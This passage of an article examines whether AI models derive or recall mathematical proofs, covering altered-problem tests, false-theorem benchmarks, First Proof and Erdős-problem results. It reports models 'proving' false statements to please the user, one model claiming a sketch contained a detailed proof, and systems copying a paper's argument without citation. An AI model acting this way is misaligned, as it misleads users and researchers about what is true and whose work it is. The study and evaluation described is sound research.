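Altering a problem lowered these models' accuracy two to three times as much as giving it random names. The newest large model that Hao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed the same pattern on a sample of 100 problems. Random names lowered its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and altering the problems lowered it by 23.7 points, from 56.6% to 32.9%.

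Some of the drop must come from the altered problems being harder, as the cubic equation in the buoy problem suggests. Hao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare each original with its altered version. The model was given both problems and both solutions in random order, without being told which was the original. It rated 487 of the altered versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On the 537 pairs of similar difficulty, average accuracy across 18 models fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about 10 points over all the pairs. The most damaging renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the same problems.

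Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the overall drop, although a language model's rating is an imperfect control. When Hao and colleagues kept only the 333 pairs whose problems and solutions had similar lengths, the drop was 5.6 points. Length is also a crude measure of difficulty, but in both checks the drop was still larger than the one from renaming.

The remaining drop may not come from recall. Hao and colleagues describe it as a failure to carry a plan into a new setting. They also argue that models are unlikely to have trained on accurate copies of the older problems, because most of these existed only in scanned books. Gulati and colleagues assume that models have seen many Putnam problems online. If Hao and colleagues are right, stored solutions can't explain much of the remaining drop, and a model that derived its proof of the original problem can still fail an altered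 version.

Chance also affects the results. Hao and colleagues took cases in which one of four models had solved an original problem but failed a variant, and gave that model the variant again without any help. On this second try, the models solved 23–27% of the renamed problems, depending on the type of renaming, and 16% of the altered ones. Some failures also had little to do with mathematics. When Claude Opus 4 failed a problem with misleading names after solving the original, 63% of its answers were extremely short or less than a quarter as long as its original solution, apparently because it ended the attempt early.

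Repeating the test removes some of this noise. In three runs on 87 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 40–44% on the originals and 17–22% on the altered versions. The drop on this sample was clearly real, but its cause was uncertain.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

False theorems seem to avoid the problem of difficulty, because a model only needs to avoid writing a bad proof, not find a new one. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models "prove" false statements, using 504 problems from contests held in 2025. Of these, 321 were originally proof problems and 183 were final-answer problems.

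OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used each official solution to write a false version of the problem that would look plausible to someone who didn't know the original. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded the poor ones. One problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version is to prove that all its roots are real. Another contest problem is to find every function that satisfies a particular equation, and the false version is to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

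Petrov and colleagues counted a response as a failure if the model tried to prove the false statement without noticing the error, and as a pass if it pointed out the error or recovered the true theorem. GPT-5-mini classified each response by a majority of three votes, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

| Model | Original problems solved (%) | False statements "proved" (%) |
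|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Grok 4 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4 | 70.2 |

The abstract for the 2026 conference version of *BrokenMath* still names GPT-5 as the best model, so these rates describe models from 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a regularly updated test that applies the same idea to research mathematics. It takes claims from the abstracts of new papers, changes them so that they must be false if the originals are true, and asks models to prove them.

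These failures aren't evidence of recall. Petrov and colleagues chose problems from 2025 because most of the models had finished training before the solutions came out. A model that "proves" a false version of a problem it has never seen can't be recalling the proof of the original. It may be following the user's instructions, a tendency that Petrov and colleagues call sycophancy. When they told the models to check the statement before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34.1 points. When they made a false theorem look like the model's own suggestion, failure rates rose by up to 15.6 points.

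Ability also affects the result. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. The lower figure is the more useful baseline for a disputed proof, because the model has already proved the true theorem. To use the test to detect recall, researchers would have to show that models fail more often on false versions of old, well-known theorems than on false versions of equally hard new ones. BrokenMath contains no old theorems for comparison.

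The text of a false proof might reveal more than the failure rate does. A proof that closely follows a published solution and then states the wrong conclusion would suggest recall, at least if the published solution contains arbitrary choices. A proof with a new mistake would suggest that the model was at least trying to construct an argument. This comparison would need proofs in ordinary language, since Lean rejects any proof of a false statement.

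### Why a newly solved problem is hard to vary

Somebody usually knows which variants of a contest problem are true and roughly how hard they are, but perhaps nobody knows this for a newly solved open problem. Small changes can have very different effects even on the theorem that no n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. Replacing the 1 with a 2 makes it obviously false, because every prime n divides 2ⁿ − 2. Replacing the 1 with a 3 also makes it false, but the smallest counterexample, 4,700,063,497, is too large to find by hand. A tester who relied on small cases would have marked a model wrong for refusing to prove this last version.

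A slightly altered theorem can also be an open problem. Every prime p divides 2ᵖ − 2, but p² rarely does. For decades mathematicians knew of only two primes whose squares do, 1093 and 3511, and couldn't determine whether there were infinitely many.

At the other extreme, a change can make a research problem trivial. In the clique problem, every clique must give an odd number on at least one parity check. If we change "odd" to "even", a single check that picks out no lines is enough, because every clique gives zero on it, and zero is even.

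Experts who understand the new proof are best placed to make fair variants, because they can work out where it uses each assumption and what follows if that assumption changes. But the variants they can prove will mostly be provable by the same method. A model that had recalled the method could then prove them too, so its success would be little evidence that it had derived the original proof. If a variant needs a new method, failure is also little evidence of recall, because the variant may be much harder. The most useful variant would be unpublished and need a new step of moderate difficulty, like the squaring step in the altered theorem.

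A tester can always rename the terms in a theorem, but a model may recognise a famous problem in any notation. False versions are easier to make if the new proof gives an exact answer, since any other answer is wrong. For the clique problem, a tester could ask for a proof that one check fewer than the true minimum is enough. But a model might reject this statement because it remembers the answer, so passing would not be evidence that the model derived the proof.

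Testing many variants of one theorem would add limited evidence. With the likelihood ratio of about 1.2 from the Putnam experiment, ten failed variants would give a combined ratio of only about 8 if the failures were independent. The actual ratio would be lower, because a single missing idea can make a model fail all ten.

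## First Proof: research problems with unpublished solutions

Many tests of whether a model derived or recalled a proof need problems whose solutions it can't have seen. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) explains that AI systems now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they solved a problem or found its solution. The mathematicians therefore used questions from their own research that they had solved but not yet posted online. If there is no solution to recall or retrieve, a model that proves the result should have derived it. This mostly works, but a model can still take the decisive idea from a published paper on a related problem.

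### The February batch

The organisers published the questions on 5 February, posted their own solutions in encrypted form, and decrypted them on 13 February. Between those dates, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the web. Most questions came from lemmas, the intermediate results of larger papers. Each proof was about five pages or shorter.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. It judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It initially thought the same of its proof for problem 2, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia did about as well. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions.

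OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that several other submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could then judge how much of the work was human.

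### Four problems with relevant material online

The organisers also tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro. Their comments on these trials show that closely related material was available for at least four of the ten problems.

For problem 1, Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. Neither model filled in the gaps, so the sketch was not enough for them to produce a proof.

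Problem 9 was a harder case of a theorem that Joe Kileel and two colleagues had published in 2024. The best answer was essentially correct. It used the same equations as Kileel's unpublished solution but gave a different proof that they had the required properties. Kileel thought a model that found and understood the 2024 paper would have a head start.

Problem 10 was about solving a large system of equations efficiently when some of the data is missing. The best answer needed less computation than the solution by the problem's contributor, Tammy Kolda, because it used an idea she hadn't thought of. She searched for the idea and found it in a 2016 paper. A model's solution can therefore differ from the contributor's and still have a published source.

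The models' attempts at problem 5 followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall, but so did the proof by Andrew Blumberg and his collaborators.

In the organisers' trials, the public models solved only problems 9 and 10, which were also the first two that OpenAI's internal model solved. Three of the five problems that OpenAI probably solved (5, 9 and 10) had closely related published work. Problems 4 and 6 are better evidence of derivation. Problem 4 is an inequality about how closely the roots of polynomials cluster. Problem 6 is about whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only weakly connected to one another. The organisers mention no close source for either in their comments, and the public models failed on both. But because OpenAI's staff gave the model some guidance, even these two proofs don't show what it could do alone.

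### Stricter rules in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test. In February, the organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on their chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the June batch, they asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no copy. Contributors also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find.

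In April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These trials also served as a search for earlier solutions. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

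The organisers then ran the test themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. The systems could use only publicly available models but could fetch some material, such as papers, from the internet. Two or three referees from a group of thirty specialists judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, logs and costs.

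OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three university teams entered harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work.

| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil might have solved all seven by itself, but OpenAI server errors kept it from submitting anything for problem 6, which two other systems solved using the same base model. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven because some solutions were close to the line between minor and major revisions.

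### A proof translated from a published paper

One of the June problems was an unpublished question whose answer had largely been published. A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper whose ends are joined after a half twist. In a 2025 paper, Richard Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the smoothly bent paper with flat triangles that may stretch and shrink in certain ways, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

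Schwartz had written in his advance statement that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its arguments to the new setting. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. UCLA's system didn't cite the paper either, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. Someone working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same terms and letters, so these matches are very strong evidence of borrowing. They don't show whether the systems recalled the paper or retrieved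 it during the run.

The second half of the problem required bands with proportions as close to √3 as desired. ProofCouncil built them from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees, so it may well have derived this half of its solution, although it took the decisive idea for the first half from a paper.

Nature described the June problems as absent from the training data. That is probably true of Schwartz's question, but the training data may well have included his published argument. The April trials didn't reveal this because none of the models managed to adapt his proof in 30 minutes. Such trials can catch a solution that is easy to find, but not an idea that takes more work to apply.

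Another June problem, in computability theory, is harder to judge. It asks for a mathematical structure whose symmetries are all computable but can't all be defined from one fixed set of elements. The solutions from UCLA's system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro resembled published work by Dan Turetsky, which neither cited. Referees thought it reasonably likely that the systems had encountered Turetsky's paper, partly because its title shared keywords with the problem. That is much weaker evidence than Schwartz's labels. The two solutions also resembled each other, but this adds little because both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro.

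Cost didn't indicate whether a proof was borrowed. ProofCouncil cost $86 on Schwartz's problem, but only $44 on a problem about a newly defined geometric object. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 on every problem, solved or not.

### Solutions that the contributors had not found

A leak of the contributor's solution can't explain a model's proof that has a different main idea. The June batch produced some good examples.

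Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti contributed a problem about a system that behaves like a string with fixed ends. Random noise shakes the string constantly, and an extra force pushes it wherever its height is exactly zero. They asked whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of random motion. It can't, and they had taken four to five weeks to prove it. Their proof used a property that holds only in the limit of long times, while ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result that holds after any finite time. Roughly, any set of shapes that has probability zero in the long run without the extra force also has probability zero with it. A standard argument then shows that the long-run pattern is unique.

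All three referees rated this proof essentially flawless. It uses Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, a published tool for controlling the total effect of many small random contributions, but applies it differently from the human proof. Kolda's experience is a reason for some caution, since the main idea could still come from a paper the referees didn't know. But the referees were specialists, so it is more likely that the model derived the proof than recalled it.

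Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a question about weights that add up to 1. Suppose we keep each weight independently with probability p. For which values of p do the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are? Their main idea was to connect this to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many groups of numbers from a list have a nonnegative sum. They then used a partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

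None of the four systems made that connection. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is a positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The 2/k result appears to be new. The referees passed the solution although it missed the contributors' main idea. If the contributors' solution had leaked, ProofCouncil would probably have used that idea.

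Sucharit Sarkar contributed a problem about a geometric object whose definition appears to be completely new, so a published answer is unlikely. All four systems solved it, but it was fairly easy. Sarkar and his coauthors had spent two or three hours trying to prove the statement, then found a counterexample as soon as they looked for one.

### The October batch

The third batch used problems with proofs of up to 12 pages and gave negative marks for wrong answers to discourage bad proofs. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

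*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean, a university harness, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, the only system built on a model with public weights, solved none.

ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean could all search the web, so some ideas in their proofs may have come from related work they found there. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Running the same systems without search would help show how much they depended on it. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027.

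*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a similar test in number theory. The test used eight results that its organisers had proved but not published, and two open conjectures.

### New competitions and textbook problems

New problems are easier to get from competitions than from researchers' unpublished work. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions. A model released before a competition can't have trained on its official solutions. *MathArena* also confirmed that contamination had affected scores on older benchmarks.

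This gives MathArena far more problems than a First Proof batch, but weaker protection against recall. A new competition problem may closely resemble an old one, and contest solutions usually go online soon after the contest, so models released later may have trained on them.

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) allows another comparison, using university-level problems. The researchers collected 272 problems from sources such as textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded them. OpenAI's o3-deep-research then searched the web for solutions and found them for 88 problems but not for 126. The researchers excluded the other 58 as unclear. Five models attempted each of the remaining 214 problems, giving 1,070 model–problem pairs, and experts graded the proofs.

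The pass rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher for problems with solutions online, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a fair amount of recall. About 67.7% of all the proofs passed. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{0.677\times0.323\left(\frac{1}{440}+\frac{1}{630}\right)}\approx0.057.$$

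The true difference could therefore be between about −4.6 and 6.8 points. The real range is probably wider because the same problems were hard for several models.

If the models had memorised complete solutions to a fifth of the 88 problems, they would have solved about two thirds of those anyway, so memory would raise the pass rate by only about 0.2 × 0.323, or 6.5 points. That is just inside the range of −4.6 to 6.8 points, so the models could have recalled a fifth of the proofs and still produced this result. The comparison can't show which proofs those would be.

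The comparison also assumes that models hadn't seen solutions to the other 126 problems. A solution that o3-deep-research missed could still be in the training data, for example in a book that isn't on the open web. If models had memorised solutions to problems in both groups, the pass rates could be similar even though the models were recalling many of their answers.

### Drafts, coauthors and problems that work only once

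First Proof depends on contributors keeping their solutions private, which the organisers can't fully check. A contributor may have used an AI tool to draft a proof before hearing about the test, or described the idea to colleagues who later used one. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy first worked on their June problem in 2020, years before First Proof existed. Sarkar's problem comes from a joint paper with Robert Lipshitz and Lenhard Ng, so at least three people knew the answer. There is no evidence that any of these solutions leaked, but the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a leak through unpublished drafts is possible.

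The controls are much better at excluding human help than borrowed ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, argue that controlled tests can fix unreported failures, hidden costs and unclear human guidance, but not contamination. They follow Terence Tao in treating contamination as a spectrum from copied solutions to new combinations of known techniques. Schwartz's problem and the random string both had unpublished solutions, and ProofCouncil passed both, but they are at quite different points on that spectrum.

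A high score on unpublished problems still raises the prior odds that the model derived a disputed proof of similar difficulty. But ten problems give only a rough success rate. If we treat them as a random sample, a score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A high score is also weak evidence about proofs of famous open problems, which are usually much harder than a lemma with a proof of 12 pages or less.

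The organisers can't easily make the batches larger, because they estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Once they publish the solutions, any model trained afterwards may have seen them, so each new generation of models needs new problems. The old problems remain useful for testing models that finished training before the solutions came out, as long as web search is off. Researchers could use the old problems to build the baseline that a token-cost test needs, or to check how often a model can name a decisive step without reasoning.

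## The Erdős problems that were already solved

Unpublished problems are scarce, so most claims about AI proofs concern published ones. Somebody then has to search the literature for earlier solutions, which are easy to miss, as the Erdős problems show. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched the online catalogue of these problems in 2023. By January 2026 he had listed 1,179 of them and marked 41% as solved.

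The "open" status of the other problems reflects Bloom's current belief. He warns on each problem's page that there may be papers he doesn't know about, and asks readers to search the literature themselves before putting much effort into the problem.

### Ten problems in October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

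eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. He added that all had been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented, "This is embarrassing." The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Bloom still thought the literature search was impressive.

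GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions and supplied the references, so nobody needed a test to identify their source. The next mistake involved a proof that a model had written. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first previously unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that a few hours later another user pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. Barreto admitted the mistake, wrote that he had now made it twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

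### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

The correction came from a team that had already seen the 1977 paper in the output of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. In early December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and 212 passed.

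Mathematicians then graded the answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and found that 137 of the remaining 200 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a version of the problem Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. The other 13 correctly solved the intended problem.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Apparently new solution | 652, 1051 |
| Apparently new solution to part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
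| Aletheia gave its own solution, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia identified a solution in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions. Feng and colleagues write that checking for earlier solutions was harder than checking the proofs. Their own specialists searched first, then they consulted outside experts and circulated the solutions privately. Readers found more earlier solutions after publication. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four during this process, each time because of problems in sorting out the literature rather than a mathematical error.

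Feng and colleagues therefore treat their count of four as an upper limit. They judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. The most substantial is probably problem 1051, which concerns whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ … that grow at least about as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1. It asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) over all n is always irrational. Aletheia proved that it is, using a classical method. Feng and colleagues knew of work on similar sums but found no human argument that the proof seemed to follow directly.

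For problem 652, Aletheia applied a known theorem about how often points can lie on curves. It cited a theorem from 1992 that Feng and colleagues could not find, and it gave both exponents as 2/3, where a similar published theorem has 3/5 and 4/5. These errors suggest that the model recalled the theorem from its weights, since it would probably have got the exponents right if it had copied them from an open page. A model can recall a theorem and still derive the proof that uses it, but here little was left to derive.

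### Whether the model used the earlier solution

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source. They searched Aletheia's logs for signs that it had taken its answers to problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089 directly from the earlier solutions, and found none. The absence of such signs is reasonable evidence against retrieval, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out recall.

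For problem 935, the dates also help to rule out recall. The problem concerns the powerful part of a number, which keeps only the primes that divide it at least twice. One of its questions is whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed any fixed multiple of n². Aletheia used whole-number solutions of x² − 8y² = 1. If n = 8y², then n + 1 = x², and both numbers are entirely powerful, as with 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. Aletheia then showed that n + 2 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

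After the study came out, Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that he had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025, under problem 367. Aletheia's run began twelve days later. According to the logs, it did not open the page, and the comment was posted after the base model's knowledge cut-off. Van Doorn and Aletheia therefore almost certainly arrived at the construction separately. The method is well known to experts, and Feng and colleagues rate the argument as a graduate-student exercise, so both may have drawn on the same common knowledge.

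Problem 397 looks more suspicious at first. It asks whether a product of central binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose m objects from 2m, can equal another such product in only finitely many ways, if no coefficient appears twice. Aletheia found an infinite family of solutions, starting with

$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50}=\binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}.$$

In general, the values of m are k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 on the left, and k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1 on the right. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same counterexample. People noticed only after that that the problem was essentially the Chinese contest question from 2012.

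An expression like 8k² − 8k + 2 looks like an arbitrary choice that two systems would hardly make independently. In fact, the other terms force it. The coefficients for k and 2k − 2, divided by those for k − 1 and 2k, give

$$\frac{(2k-1)^2}{(4k-1)(4k-3)},$$

and exactly one pair of neighbouring coefficients cancels this fraction. The systems needed to agree only on the first four terms, which are fairly simple. The match is still some evidence of a common source, because both could have trained on the contest solution, but it is much weaker than the final formula suggests.

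Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are enough to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai had solved it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's log contains many references to the paper's sequel but none to the paper itself, and Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

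The proof itself seems less conclusive, because a model that knew only the sequel could have produced it. Aletheia openly took the upper bound from the sequel. For the lower bound, it used a standard construction, the set of all strings of d + 1 zeros and ones with exactly n − 1 ones. For large d, both bounds are close to dⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, which answers the question.

Even a developer with the logs may be unable to tell whether a model derived a proof or recalled it. Another internal Google model proved a stronger version of Problem 75, and the researchers later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper. They had trouble telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarised it. They then learned that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper Bloom's site had followed, so the question of credit no longer mattered.

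An earlier solution can also be evidence against recall. After an AI solution to problem 281 appeared, people found one in the literature with a different proof. The claim that the result was new was wrong, but the model had evidently not copied the earlier proof.

### How much an empty search is worth

If nobody finds an earlier solution, the result depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose e is the probability that an earlier solution exists, and c is the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search, the probability that one exists is

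$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}.$$

Aletheia's results suggest that e is roughly 5/9 or more for problems of this kind, because five of the nine solutions that once looked new later turned out not to be. Suppose e is 5/9 and a further search would find 80% of existing solutions (an invented figure). If that search found nothing, there would still be a 20% chance that a solution exists. If the search would find only half of them, the chance would be about 38%. For a famous problem with e = 0.05, an 80% search that found nothing would leave a chance of only about 1%.

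These are probabilities that an earlier solution exists. The probability that the model recalled one is lower, because the solution would also have to be in the training data and the model would have to have memorized enough of it to reproduce the key steps.

Solutions to obscure problems are hard to find because a paper may solve a problem without mentioning it. Anyone looking for citations of Erdős would probably have missed the remark in the 1981 paper. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it. Van Doorn's comment was on Bloom's own site, but under a different problem number. A search in English may also miss papers in other languages.

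Some solutions never appear in print. Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus had both solved problem 591 by 1999, but Darby didn't publish his proof, and Schipperus's paper appeared in 2010. Feng and colleagues suspect that mathematicians may have already found even the solutions that still look new but thought them too minor to publish, or may have proved more general theorems that imply them. In their experience, human mathematicians very rarely publish results that turn out to be old. They think this happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because many are so simple that they wouldn't have attracted attention if a human had found them.

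The solution to problem 728 may well be new, but much of its method is not, which a search for earlier solutions would not show. Barreto and Price obtained the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, shortly after the mistake over problem 333. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* names KoishiChan, who had also corrected the claim about 333, as the volunteer who searched for earlier solutions and found none. This is a better search than most AI proofs receive. But Barreto, who was also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments and appears to be inspired by the number theorist Carl Pomerance's work.

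A search for the theorem's statement would miss this kind of borrowing, so c is probably much lower for a borrowed idea than for a complete solution.

### FrontierMath Erdős and problems that many people have tried

Bloom used to object to treating his whole list as a test of AI, partly because so many of the problems were obscure. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then built a benchmark from the problems Bloom considered the hardest and most interesting. They chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and Bloom judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

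Some tests use open problems because a model can't reproduce a complete solution that isn't in the literature. They rely on the same kind of literature search as before, which could miss an existing solution. But most of these problems have received a lot of attention over several decades, so the chance of a missed solution should be far smaller than it was for Aletheia's problems.

Every model works in the same harness, without human help. The model can run programs, use Lean and computer algebra, store notes and delegate tasks to subagents. The harness has no internet access but includes an offline collection of 476,000 pure mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a checker confirms that it has proved exactly the required statement.

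These rules prevent a model from retrieving a newer paper, but the model can still take ideas from the collection or recall them from its training data.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The four other models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. It also disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result from the score because the run went over budget. OpenAI had not yet announced the model's prices, and the harness had used prices that were about half the real ones.

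Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

Repeated attempts can show whether a model keeps producing the same proof. Problem 126 concerns a set of n whole numbers and asks how many different primes must divide the sums of two of its members. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number is at least a constant multiple of log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem in all four attempts, using what appear to be three distinct arguments, which give lower bounds proportional to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). If the model had stored one unpublished proof, it would probably have repeated it, so the variety suggests that it searched for an argument each time.

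The six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, while the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Two matching proofs are weak evidence of recall, because one approach may be the easiest for the model to find. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their comparison as superficial and say that whether two proofs are really different can be a matter of opinion.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release, which Liu describes as 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Epoch AI notes that the latest published knowledge cut-off of any model it has tested is June 2026, before any of the conjectures had been solved. To compare later models fairly, testers can leave out every conjecture solved before a model's cut-off.

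A new solution to an open problem can still rely heavily on earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that recombining known results "can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics", but admit it can be hard to judge where a solution falls between recombining known results and reproducing an old solution. Even a famous problem might need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

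Their two clearest examples are quite different. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about graphs, which consist of points and lines joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that if a graph with n points has more than (k − 2)n/2 lines, it contains every tree with k points. GPT-6 Astra's proof considers all possible orderings of the n points and counts how often the first point is joined to a later one. If the graph has m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the graph lacks some tree with k points, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

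$$2m(n-1)!\le (k-2)\,n!,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{(k-2)n}{2}.$$

Counting over all orderings is a familiar technique in combinatorics, which would put the proof closer to recombination. But mathematicians had studied the conjecture for more than sixty years without finding this argument. The proof is so short and the problem so well known that someone would probably have noticed an earlier publication.

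Problem 571 asks how quickly the maximum number of lines in a graph can grow if the graph must not contain a particular smaller graph. Bloom considers its solution the most difficult of the five. Many papers had already proved special cases, and he expects experts will need some time to work out how the AI's proof relates to them.

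## How experts judge originality: the unit distance disproof and OpenAI's later releases

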